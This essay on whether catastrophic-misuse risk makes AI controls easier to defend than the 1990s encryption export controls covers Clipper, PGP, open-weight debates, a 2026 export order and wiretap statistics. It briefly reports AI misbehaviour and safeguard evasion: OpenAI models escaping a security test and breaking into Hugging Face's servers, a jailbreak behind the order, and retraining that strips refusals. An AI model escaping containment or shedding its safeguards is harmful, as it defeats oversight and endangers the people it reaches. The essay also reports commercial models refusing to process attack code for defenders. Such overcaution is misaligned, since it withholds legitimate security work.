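# Whether the risk of catastrophic misuse makes AI controls easier to defend than encryption controls

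## The encryption fight of the 1990s and the argument about AI

The crypto wars were a political and legal fight over government limits on strong encryption, chiefly in the United States from 1991 to 2000. Strong encryption scrambles data so that no one without the key, including a government, can read it in practice. The US government restricted the export of strong encryption software, tried to build in access for its own agencies, and eventually lifted most of the restrictions.

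Opponents of limits on powerful AI models cite the outcome of the 1990s encryption fight as a precedent, especially against limits on models that anyone can download. Defenders of limits reply that encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a capable AI model could help someone cause mass harm.

### What encryption does, and why the agencies objected

A cipher combines a method with a key. *Encryption and Globalization* (Swire and Ahmad, 2012) gives the simplest case, which shifts every letter two places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "c". The method is the shifting and the key is the number 2. An eavesdropper who knows the method has only 26 keys to try. Modern ciphers make guessing harder by having far more keys. Engineers measure the length of a key in bits, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key is one of 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.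 By 1996 cryptographers had shown that equipment costing $400 could find a 40-bit key in five hours. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so the same equipment would need about 37 years to find one, though a richer attacker could buy a much faster machine.

Older ciphers had another weakness: both parties needed the same secret key, and someone had to deliver it. Governments could afford couriers. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described in 1976, removed the need for delivery. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. Two strangers can then write to each other in private. The internet made this valuable to ordinary people, because an email passes through machines whose owners neither party knows.

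The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, had the most to lose from widespread encryption. Froomkin (1996), a law professor writing during the fight, describes a less obvious loss in *It Came From Planet Clipper*. While few people encrypted, an encrypted message drew attention to its sender, but once everybody encrypted, the important messages would be hidden among the rest. Police worried that a lawful wiretap on an encrypted call would yield only noise. In its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), the Clinton White House predicted that terrorists, drug dealers and other criminals would make extensive use of freely available encryption.

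The legal tool was export control, which requires a government licence before an item, software or technical information goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. US law put encryption software on the Munitions List, under the same rules as fighter jets. The State Department issued the licences, usually after referring the application to the Defense Department and the NSA. According to Froomkin, officials generally refused licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits, apart from favoured uses such as banking, and nobody could say exactly why the limit was 40. An unlicensed exporter risked up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to a million dollars, according to the defence lawyer Philip Dubois in *Dubois' correspondence*.

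The law restricted only the export of encryption tools, so Americans could use any cipher at home and even send encrypted messages abroad. In practice the rule affected the home market too, since most software companies wanted to sell one version everywhere. Windows 95 came with no encryption. Netscape, however, kept two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else.

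### From PGP to the rules of January 2000

In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution in favour of government access to encrypted messages. Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer, feared that a binding law would follow, so he rushed to release a free email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). In June 1991 a friend posted it for him to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, with the label "US only". In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann recalled that the label was only advisory, though he had believed it controlled where the posting went, and that PGP soon spread abroad.

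The Customs Service took an interest in Philip Zimmermann shortly after the second version of his encryption program came out in September 1992, and investigated him for three years on suspicion of exporting a munition. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's entire source code (the text that programmers write) as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read, and asked the State Department whether the book needed a licence. Zimmermann reported in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, written for a later court case, that the department had not answered. He added that the government had treated the code in another printed book as public but classed a floppy disk with essentially the same code as a defence article.

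Prosecutors closed the case against Zimmermann in January 1996 and gave no reasons. His lawyer, Dubois, warned in his *News Release* (1996) that exporting encryption software was still a crime.

Between the two ends of that investigation the government tried a different approach, key escrow, in which a copy of each encryption key sits where the government can obtain it with legal authority. The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, in April 1993. It worked in these steps:

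1. The manufacturer burned a permanent key into each chip, and two separate government agencies each kept half of a copy.
2. When two Clipper telephones connected, they agreed on a fresh key for that one call. Each also transmitted the call's key in locked form, together with the chip's serial number.
3. Police with a wiretap order recorded the call, read the serial number with a special decoder, and took it to the two agencies.
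4. With both halves of the permanent key in hand, they unlocked the key to the call and listened.

Froomkin points out that the police could then decrypt every later call on that telephone, whoever was at the other end. Use of the chip was voluntary. The administration offered a cipher much stronger than the standard one, and later easier export, in return for access. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), the White House declined to call for a ban on other encryption or to recognise a right to unbreakable encryption.

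Few people bought the Clipper chip. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip so that the escrowed key would not decrypt the call. Accounts of how industry responded differ. Swire and Ahmad write that manufacturers were never enthusiastic about the chip, whereas Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, describes industry leaders who agreed to make or sell products that used it. Swire writes as a participant, having chaired the White House working group that prepared the eventual change of policy.

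On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Foley counts this as a relaxation, but it was modest. Under the president's memorandum, *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 1996), exporters still needed a licence for every destination, and encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List. Posting encryption software on an internet site that foreigners could reach now counted as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions.

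In his executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) justified controlling encryption software by what it could do, regardless of any information it might also convey. He also determined that exports could do harm even where foreigners could already get comparable products elsewhere, and that the facts about foreign availability had to stay secret. Both positions bear directly on AI models, which are also software that conveys information and performs a function, and for which the availability of foreign equivalents is also disputed.

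In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee passed a bill, drafted in large part by the FBI, that would have made it a crime to produce or distribute encryption within the United States without a government back door. Opponents in Congress blocked it, and the administration then relaxed its export controls in stages. In September 1998 it eased exports of 56-bit products and stopped requiring exporters to plan for government access to keys. On 16 September 1999 it lifted most of the remaining controls. Under the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), companies could export encryption of any key length, after a technical review, to any non-government customer outside seven countries that Washington listed as supporters of terrorism. Participants still debate why the administration reversed itself. At the time, it was losing in court to Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician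 who wanted to publish his own cipher.

The Commerce Department put the policy into rules on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) also freed publicly available source code from review, provided that the publisher sent the government a copy or the web address. The government kept some control, however. Sales of many products to foreign governments still needed a licence, and the embargo on the seven countries stayed. Nearly two decades later, the digital-rights group EFF, which had represented Bernstein, was still telling programmers how to send in their notices.

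### Model weights and why publication is final

The AI models now in dispute consist mostly of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. Developers set the weights by training the model. The program predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Anyone who has the file of finished weights and enough computing power can run the model, and can also change its behaviour by training it further on material they choose.

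Users can reach a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through the developer's service. Every request passes through computers that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use, refuse a request, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, as Meta did with its Llama models.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, because a downloaded copy works without any connection to the developer, who cannot see how it is used or switch it off. The refusals that a developer trains into a model are part of its weights, and further training can weaken or remove them. If a dangerous capability comes to light a month after release, the developer of a closed model can block it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page and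 publish a safer version, but earlier copies will keep working. Zimmermann likewise could not recall PGP once it had spread from Usenet.

Unlike PGP, which ran on cheap home computers of the early 1990s, the largest AI models need specialised hardware that most people would have to rent, so downloading a model does not give everyone equal use of it. A closed model stays closed only while its developer keeps the weights secure, because a thief who copies them has everything that publication would have provided.

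### The argument in premises

The defenders' reply to the precedent is an argument with several parts:

1. Encryption's worst harms were limited and indirect.
2. Capable AI can add to the chance of mass harm.
3. The encryption controls lost because their costs exceeded the harm they prevented.
4. AI controls can be made effective, and narrow enough to leave most harmless uses alone.
5. The cost of AI controls to liberty is bearable.

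So AI controls are easier to defend than encryption controls were.

These premises need different kinds of evidence. The harms of encryption have a historical record, which consists of the crimes that police could not solve or prevent because they could not read a message, and the forecasts that officials made. The harm was indirect because somebody else still had to commit the crime. Much of the harm at issue with AI has not happened, so the evidence comes from experiments on uplift, which is how much a tool increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. The experiments have to measure this increase over what the same person could already do with a search engine and a library.

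The claim that the encryption controls lost because their drawbacks outweighed their benefits combines a judgement about policy with a claim about cause. Only the record of what officials, legislators and judges did can support the causal claim. If the controls fell mainly because software crossed borders regardless of the law, the greater harm possible from AI misuse would not fix the same weakness in AI controls.

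Judging whether AI controls can work requires engineering knowledge and the history of other controls on dangerous knowledge, such as those on nuclear and biological research. The answer also depends on the control, because evidence about a ban on publishing certain weights may not apply to an export licence, a test before release or a limit on who may use a closed model. How much the controls would restrict liberty depends on constitutional law, who would lose access to what, and how governments have used such powers before.

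Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that AI controls are easier to defend than encryption controls. People often confuse this with the stronger conclusion that AI controls are justified. Let H be the harm a technology threatens, e the share of it that a control prevents, and C the total harm and expense the control causes. On this accounting, the control is worth having only if e × H is greater than C. Suppose encryption threatens 10 units of harm, and a control prevents a tenth of it with C at 10, for a net loss of 9. Suppose AI threatens 1,000 units, a hundred times as much, and a control prevents a fiftieth of it with C at 25, for a net loss of 5. The AI control comes out ahead of the encryption control but still does more harm than good.

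Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, and people who regard free speech or privacy as a right will refuse to count its loss as one drawback among others. The calculation still shows what each conclusion depends on. The claim that AI controls are easier to defend than encryption controls depends partly on what happened in the 1990s, because it compares the two. The claim that AI controls are justified depends only on how much harm there is to prevent, how much of it a control would stop, and what drawbacks the control would have. The encryption fight matters to that claim as evidence about the last two.

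## Who compares AI controls with the crypto wars, and what they claim

People who cite the crypto wars against AI controls draw up to four lessons from them:

1. Controls on software fail, because copies spread whatever the law is.
2. Code is speech, so the US constitution limits the government's power to stop people from sharing it.
3. Official alarms about encryption proved exaggerated, so alarms about AI deserve the same doubt.
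4. Openness makes everyone safer, because defenders get the same tools as attackers and more people look for faults.

The claims are independent, so someone who denies that code is speech may still think it futile to ban its publication. Many opponents of AI limits make similar arguments without mentioning encryption. They point to open-source software, programs such as Linux whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. That history is good evidence that openness is useful but poor evidence that controls fail, because the US government never tried to keep Linux from the public, whereas it did try with encryption.

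### The debate over open models in 2023 and 2024

In early 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for public comments on open-weight models. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a Washington technology think tank, replied that officials should "learn lessons from past debates about dual-use technologies, such as encryption". Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses. The centre expected restrictions on open models to do little to reduce the risks while slowing innovation and weakening American companies against foreign ones.

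Thierer (2024), in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, reached the same conclusion by pointing to foreign competition. He wrote for the R Street Institute, a think tank that mostly opposes new limits on AI. Meta released Llama 2, then the largest open model, in July 2023. Less than two months later, a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which had about two and a half times as many weights. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but the example shows that an American restriction might have gained little time.

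A larger fight that year was over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse and to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they had done so. In 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had organised a public letter in favour of openness in AI. In August 2024 it wrote to Wiener with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organisations that develop and distribute open models. Mozilla said "a broad swath of historical evidence" favoured open source as a way to reduce risk. When the bill reached the governor, Mozilla asked him in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) to consider the serious harm the bill might do to open-source developers.

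A coalition letter that R Street published conceded that SB 1047 would ban no existing open model, but called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* called its requirements technically infeasible. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, made the free-speech argument in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It described the bill as "questionably constitutional" and compared punishing developers to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

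EFF, which had fought the encryption controls in court, told the California state senate in March 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. The bill would also have set up a public computing cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

### Controls on software fail

The comparison with encryption became much more direct on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls, the legal tool used to restrict encryption in the 1990s, to two closed models made by the AI company Anthropic. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days.

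On its blog, the security vendor Corgea compares export rules on AI with the old encryption controls, and expects them to stop only the people who obey them. The mathematics of encryption was public, so a determined enemy could build or buy a strong cipher. Corgea expects the AI rules to fail in the same way because "the attackers were never going to be the ones filing for the export license". It overstates how completely the encryption controls collapsed, since some of them outlasted the reform of January 2000. But the comparison requires only that ordinary users got strong encryption, and they did.

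LMG Security (2026), a consultancy, drew the lesson that "a ban transfers a capability rather than eliminating it" and so advised its clients to plan as if attackers already had AI as good as the restricted models.

Alec Muffett, a veteran security engineer, goes further and doubts that companies should bother to guard their model weights. *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless* lists three things that owners or governments failed to contain: the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and pirated music and films. Muffett considers Unix the closest parallel to AI. AT&T let universities have the code under strict legal terms, but people largely ignored the terms and passed copies around. Around 1995 Linux became a credible free replacement, and keeping the Unix code secret lost its value.

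By Muffett's own dates, though, about twenty years passed between the first restrictions and a competitive free substitute. That counts as failure for a company hoping to keep its product exclusive, but even a few years might be worth having for a government trying to delay a dangerous capability while it prepares defences. To count against a control meant to buy time, the encryption precedent has to show that controls stop nobody, not just that they stop people only for a while.

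The best evidence on this point from 2026 comes from Anthropic's own decision in April to limit Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to a small group of organisations. According to R Street's *Model Panic*, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, soon achieved comparable results on the same programs by running several older open models in parallel. R Street concludes that a developer can restrict a model without containing the capability. But the firms were searching programs in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than searching without knowing where to look. R Street mentions cryptography only in passing and does not use the crypto wars as a precedent.

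Nor does Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, although he gives the clearest account of why weights are hard to control. Export controls work best on physical things that officials can find, such as quantum computers, which need bulky refrigeration and shielding. Even there, he thinks controls only delay the technology's spread. Weights cost almost nothing to copy and are already on computers around the world. An open model also earns no revenue that an embargo could cut off. He adds that US export rules generally don't cover freely published software.

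### Code is speech

EFF has particular authority to make this argument because it represented Daniel Bernstein. Noble and McSherry (2026) set it out on EFF's website in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, six days after the June order. Courts in the 1990s recognised that software conveys ideas and know-how as well as doing a job, which brought it under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Noble and McSherry grant that AI models raise new questions, but argue that limits on access raise "the same constitutional and speech concerns" as the limits on encryption did. They consider export controls especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards.

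The parallel is looser for the models in the June order than for open ones. Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, while Anthropic had published nothing and sold access to weights that it kept secret. EFF therefore also relies on the rights of users, arguing that free expression requires access to such tools, which is a broader claim than Bernstein's. A developer who wants to post weights for anyone to download is in a position much closer to his.

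EFF accepts that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", and it does not claim that the First Amendment rules out all regulation.

### Official alarms proved exaggerated

This argument begins with the Clinton White House's 1994 forecast that criminals would make heavy use of encryption. The government later lifted most of its controls, and society coped. On this argument, officials who now forecast AI-assisted attacks therefore deserve less trust.

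EFF, R Street and Thierer each question the case for controlling AI, but none checks the 1990s forecasts about encryption. EFF wrote in June 2026 that "nothing about Mythos is so uniquely dangerous that it warrants exceptional export controls", since other developers were already closing the gap. The same post discusses the 1990s, but only for the constitutional principle. R Street reports that the jailbreak behind the order (a technique for getting a model past its refusals) also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. Thierer noted in 2024 that books, magazines and online videos had long carried instructions for making weapons.

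These arguments concern marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do, and they hold only for the models they were written about. Thierer was writing about systems far weaker than those of 2026.

The claim also supports part of the argument it attacks. If the alarms about encryption were exaggerated, then encryption's harms were limited, which is the first premise of those who defend AI controls. They can agree that the alarms of the 1990s were exaggerated and deny that the same is true of AI.

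### Openness makes everyone safer

Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* ties this claim to encryption more closely than any other work discussed here. Coin Center, which campaigns for the freedom to build and use cryptocurrency, argues that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen the Clipper chip, so its built-in weakness would have exposed law-abiding users instead.

Coin Center's modern example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The commercial models Hugging Face first used to investigate refused to process the attack code, so it finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model running on its own machines. Coin Center calls safety rules that bind only defenders "friendly fire". The incident shows that refusals can obstruct a defender investigating an attack, though developers of closed models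 could fix that particular problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version.

Coin Center is unusually frank in saying that open AI will empower criminals as well as dissidents. It accepts this because it considers concentrated power more dangerous than criminal gangs.

The broadest statement of the claim came from industry. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and American officials began to discuss restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The number of signatories rose from more than 25 at publication (SecureWorld, *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side*, 2026) to 77 a few days later (PPC Land, 2026). It had reached 235 by 2 August,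 including OpenAI, which signed late (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Microsoft reported more than 270 companies and organisations as of 3 August.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", among them modified versions that are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas many researchers can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it. The letter cites open-source software since the 1980s as its precedent and does not mention encryption. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models because they sell the chips, computing power or services that people use to run them.

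Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described it as the most prominent holdout. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post for Anthropic on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a rule against American businesses using Chinese open models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

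He proposed instead to keep advanced chips from China, to act against companies that copy a rival's model by training on its answers in bulk, and to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He said the tests would have to be global and include China to work.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disputed their argument about defenders. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, above all in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but he expects a defence would take years to organise.

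Amodei does not say what should happen when an open model fails its tests. If the developer may not publish it, mandatory testing becomes a ban on that model, though not on open models as a category. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, called Amodei's statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

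### How defenders of controls answer the precedent

Defenders of controls reject the comparison on three grounds, and few of them discuss encryption by name.

Amodei makes the argument that AI's harms are larger, but he never mentions encryption. Corgea, arguing the other side, does compare AI with encryption, and admits that its analogy is weaker on this point, since a jailbroken model that gives an attacker real new capability "isn't a fantasy".

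Others argue that a model is a working capability, whereas encryption is a means of secrecy. An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that the protection courts gave to source code in the Bernstein case should not extend to weights, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions". R Street's coalition letter suggests a difficulty with this view. It says open models play an essential role in research on how models work inside, so researchers evidently learn something from weights, even if nobody reads them like code.

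In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) presents the government's case that export rules have always covered software and that a frontier model is "exactly the kind of dual-use capability the regime exists to govern". Clinton's 1996 order used similar reasoning, treating encryption software according to what it could do. Encryption can therefore also serve as a precedent for controls. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Commerce Department has controlled exports of encryption tools for decades, although the article objects to the June order.

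The third ground is that a government can enforce limits on a closed model. Corgea again concedes the point, writing that a model offered as a service has "a real chokepoint". Stout, who opposes controls on weights, wants policy to focus on these services because the company running one can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests.

R Street disagrees, arguing that export controls need physical goods to track, and that a user can disguise their location or pass a model's answers to a foreigner. Its own account of June supports a narrower conclusion. The order did stop access, since Anthropic had cut off every user by midnight, but Anthropic could not exclude foreigners while still serving Americans. Determined users also get past the checks. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000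 fraudulent accounts.

### Writers who accept part of each case

William Reinsch ran the Commerce Department's export controls under Clinton, when the administration gave up most of its limits on encryption. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that strict American controls on encryption, satellites, night-vision equipment and semiconductors sent buyers to other suppliers and encouraged foreign rivals. But he also writes that "uncontrolled, unregulated access" to AI is dangerous. He offers no rule for choosing between these risks and ends by advising the United States to innovate faster than its competitors.

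Graylin and Rosenwasser, also in Lawfare, think export controls on a model with strong hacking abilities could be justifiable, but they call the controls on advanced chips "a cautionary tale, not a template". On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser suspect that the attempt to preserve America's lead helped its rivals catch up.

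Alexander does not discuss encryption either. He accepts that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's own, and that they also make it impossible to keep criminals from using it. He says he is neutral, and would wait until smaller attacks have shown the danger before making the case for restrictions. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, reject the choice between open and closed AI. They say openness depends on which components a developer releases, and want the law to deal with each component separately.

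The table matches each of the four claims with the premise it attacks in the case for AI controls.

| Claim | Who makes it | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on software fail | Corgea, LMG Security, Muffett and the Center for Data Innovation, citing encryption; R Street, Thierer and Stout on other grounds | AI controls can be effective. The claim also offers another explanation of why the encryption controls lost. |
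| Code is speech | EFF, citing encryption; Chamber of Progress, against SB 1047 | The cost of AI controls to liberty is bearable. |
| Official alarms proved exaggerated | EFF, R Street and Thierer, about AI only | Capable AI can add to the chance of mass harm. |
| Openness makes everyone safer | Coin Center, citing the Clipper chip; Mozilla and the signatories of the July 2026 letter, citing open-source software | Capable AI can add to the chance of mass harm, once the gains to defenders count as well; and AI controls can leave harmless uses alone. |

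## The harms claimed for encryption and for AI

The defenders' argument starts from a contrast between two harm profiles. A harm profile is the kind, size, likelihood and reversibility of the harms a technology makes possible, together with who suffers them. Five questions draw it out:

1. Does the tool hide wrongdoing or help carry it out?
2. How large is the worst case?
3. Can the harm be reversed?
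4. Can the authorities reach the same end by other means?
5. Who bears the harm?

In the 1990s American officials gave Congress alarming answers to most of these questions about encryption.

### What officials told Congress

Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told a House subcommittee in April 1995 that drug cartels and terrorists understood "the hiding and concealing power of strong encryption", according to a collection of his statements kept by EPIC, a privacy group. In *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety*, Freeh (1996) gave the Senate examples. Moscow had told Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for it, to encrypt his files. A drug trafficker had defeated a wiretap with a telephone scrambler, and a suspect in a child pornography case had encrypted the images he sent.

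A year later Freeh (1997), in *Encryption*, warned that unbreakable encryption "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". He cited a terrorist who had plotted to blow up 11 American airliners in the Far East, and whose laptop held encrypted files about the plot. But his best example of what the police stood to lose was a case without encryption, in which wiretaps let the FBI break up a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two New York tunnels while the plotters were mixing the explosives. He feared that encryption would make the next such wiretap useless.

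He wanted key recovery, a later form of key escrow in which a company or a bank could hold the spare key. He admitted that some criminals would still find encryption the government could not open. But he argued that most criminals would end up using whatever everyone else used, because they have to deal with banks and other legitimate organisations.

The intelligence agencies had a different worry, and export controls existed mainly for their sake, as Freeh said. McNamara (1999), then deputy director of the NSA, described it in *Statement for the Record*. Much of the world's traffic was still unencrypted, and she expected that lifting the controls at once would speed up foreign adversaries' use of encryption. The agency would also lose its advance look at encryption products and their buyers. She predicted "the loss of essential intelligence reporting" and weaker efforts to catch terrorists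 and people spreading weapons of mass destruction. She said an intelligence report is worthless if it arrives too late to affect a decision.

Outsiders had little evidence with which to check her claims. The Congressional Research Service's *The Encryption Debate* observed that the FBI had argued its case forcefully, while much less had been said about foreign intelligence, where secrecy was unavoidable. The police cases were better documented.

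### What encryption did to investigations

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and William Baugh, a former assistant director of the FBI, looked for actual cases behind the warnings about encryption. Starting in February 1997, they emailed a questionnaire to lists of computer-crime investigators, asked the FBI for figures, and talked to police officers in the United States and abroad. In *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Denning and Baugh (1997) reported that encryption had derailed a few investigations, including two into thefts of intellectual property and one into counterfeiting, but had not stopped most of the others.

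The FBI's computer forensics team told Denning and Baugh that it had encountered encryption in 5 to 6 percent of its 2,000 cases in 1996. From this they estimated 250 to 500 such cases a year in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide, growing by 50 to 100 percent a year. These figures include cases in which police got past the encryption. The estimate was rough, since Denning and Baugh did not attempt a full survey and left out national security cases because the information was classified.

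*Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) updated the study with a better count. Between April and December 1998, the FBI team filed 299 reports on computers it had examined. Twelve, or 4 percent, recorded encryption, and 60 recorded passwords. Freeh had told the Senate that computer cases involving "encryption and/or password protection" rose from 20 to 140 in three years, but that figure combined encryption, a serious obstacle, with passwords, which were often a minor one.

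Ames had encrypted his files with ordinary commercial software, and an investigator opened them with commercial code-breaking tools. The password was KOLOKOL, his code name and the Russian word for "bell". Investigators also decrypted the laptop of the airliner plotter, Ramzi Yousef, who had helped bomb the World Trade Center in 1993, though there was enough unencrypted evidence to convict him anyway. Other cases took longer. A government supercomputer spent several months opening the files of the hacker Kevin Poulsen, at a cost in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and recovered nearly 10,000 pages of evidence. In 1995 Dutch police seized a gangster's computer that they could not read until 1997. By then he had been convicted on other evidence, and the files proved to be of little interest.

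Encryption also defeated some investigations. Campus police dropped an investigation of a professor suspected of trafficking in child pornography because they could not decrypt his files. Investigating a fraud that took more than $60 million from at least 300 people, a Florida agent got through two encryption systems but not a third.

Denning and Baugh did not expect police successes against encryption to last. AccessData, a firm that recovered locked files for the police, opened 80 to 85 percent of those made with mass-market software, but nearly always through some flaw outside the cipher, and better products would remove those flaws. Denning and Baugh also stressed that their cases concerned seized computers, where police can ask the suspect for his password, which they cannot do while secretly tapping a line.

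The federal courts' annual wiretap reports later supplied the numbers that were missing in 1997. Mercatus Center (2016) totaled the numbers for 2001 to 2014, and The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) covered 2015. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from U.S. Courts publications, including the *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026).

| Period | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps that met encryption | Wiretaps officials could not decipher | Undeciphered share of all authorised |
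|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 147 | 15 | 0.05% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

In the series, encryption never stopped police from reading a wiretap before 2012, more than a decade after the government lifted most of its export controls. Opponents of AI limits who call the alarms of the 1990s exaggerated are right about those years. Their argument is weaker for the present, because strong encryption has since become standard on phones and messaging apps, and officials now fail to read more than a quarter of all authorised wiretaps, much as Denning and Baugh expected.

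An investigation can succeed even when police cannot understand the calls they intercept, because they can still see who is calling whom and use informants, searches and hidden microphones. According to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, wiretap investigations led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, 3 percent more than in 2024, while the number of wiretaps fell by 24 percent. Convictions fell by 30 percent, though many convictions come a year or more after the wiretap ends. Denning and Baugh had asked for a record of what happened in each case after police encountered encryption, but the wiretap statistics do not include one.

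The counts could be too high or too low. Prosecutors gave the courts no data on 329 of the 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, so the undeciphered share of the rest is probably closer to a third. The counts also leave out wiretaps that investigators never requested because they knew the suspect used an encrypted app. Prosecutors differ over what to report, according to a 2021 Federal Judicial Center study quoted in the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping*. The courts exclude foreign-intelligence wiretaps, so these numbers don't measure what the NSA lost. That exclusion may be another reason Freeh reported 12 frustrated wiretaps in 1996 alone while the courts recorded none from 2001 to 2011.

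### Hiding an attack and making one possible

The scale of the feared disaster does not distinguish encryption from AI. The airliner plot Freeh cited could have killed thousands of people. Denning and Baugh described the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 12 people and injuring about 6,000. When the Japanese authorities seized the cult's computers, they found encrypted records, and later a key on a floppy disk. The files contained plans to use weapons of mass destruction in Japan and the United States. Freeh did not mention Aum in his Senate statements of July 1996 and July 1997, but Denning and Baugh, writing for a working group on organised crime, discussed it alongside the Yousef case. Someone who heard only the warnings could have thought encryption as dangerous as AI is now.

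Any difference has to come from what the tool contributes to the attack. The expected harm from deliberate attacks over some period can be written as:

expected harm = n × a × u × L

Here n is the number of people or groups who attempt an attack, a is the chance that an attempt would work if nobody interfered, u is the chance that the authorities fail to stop it in time, and L is the loss when an attack succeeds.

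Encryption mostly raises u, the chance that the authorities fail to stop a plot. It protected Aum's records but did not help its chemists make nerve gas. Because u cannot exceed 1, concealment can increase the harm only so far. If the authorities normally stop four plots in five, u is 0.2, and perfect concealment multiplies the harm by five. If they normally stop only one in five, it raises the harm by a quarter. Encryption leaves a, the ability to carry out an attack, close to zero for the many people who would like to commit a massacre but do not know how.

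A highly capable AI model could raise *a*. Moving it from one in a thousand to one in twenty would multiply the harm by 50, even if the police worked as well as before. The other terms could rise too, since more people may try something that has become feasible, and better instructions may produce a deadlier weapon. The defenders' case rests on this causal difference. Experiments are needed to determine how much existing models raise *a*.

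However, concealment can sometimes add a great deal of harm. If the authorities stop 99 plots in 100, perfect concealment would multiply successful attacks a hundredfold, a larger increase than the AI model causes in the example. Freeh and McNamara believed that interception was stopping attacks, and given that belief their alarm was reasonable. But their case is weakened because encryption never gave anyone perfect concealment. The police kept finding the key, a printout or an accomplice who talked.

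Criminals can also use encryption to commit the crime itself. Denning and Baugh knew of a few employees who had encrypted their company's data and demanded payment for the key, none of whom had succeeded. Criminals have since made this method, now called ransomware, into a large business. Encryption still usually serves to conceal crime, and an AI model can help a criminal hide as well as act.

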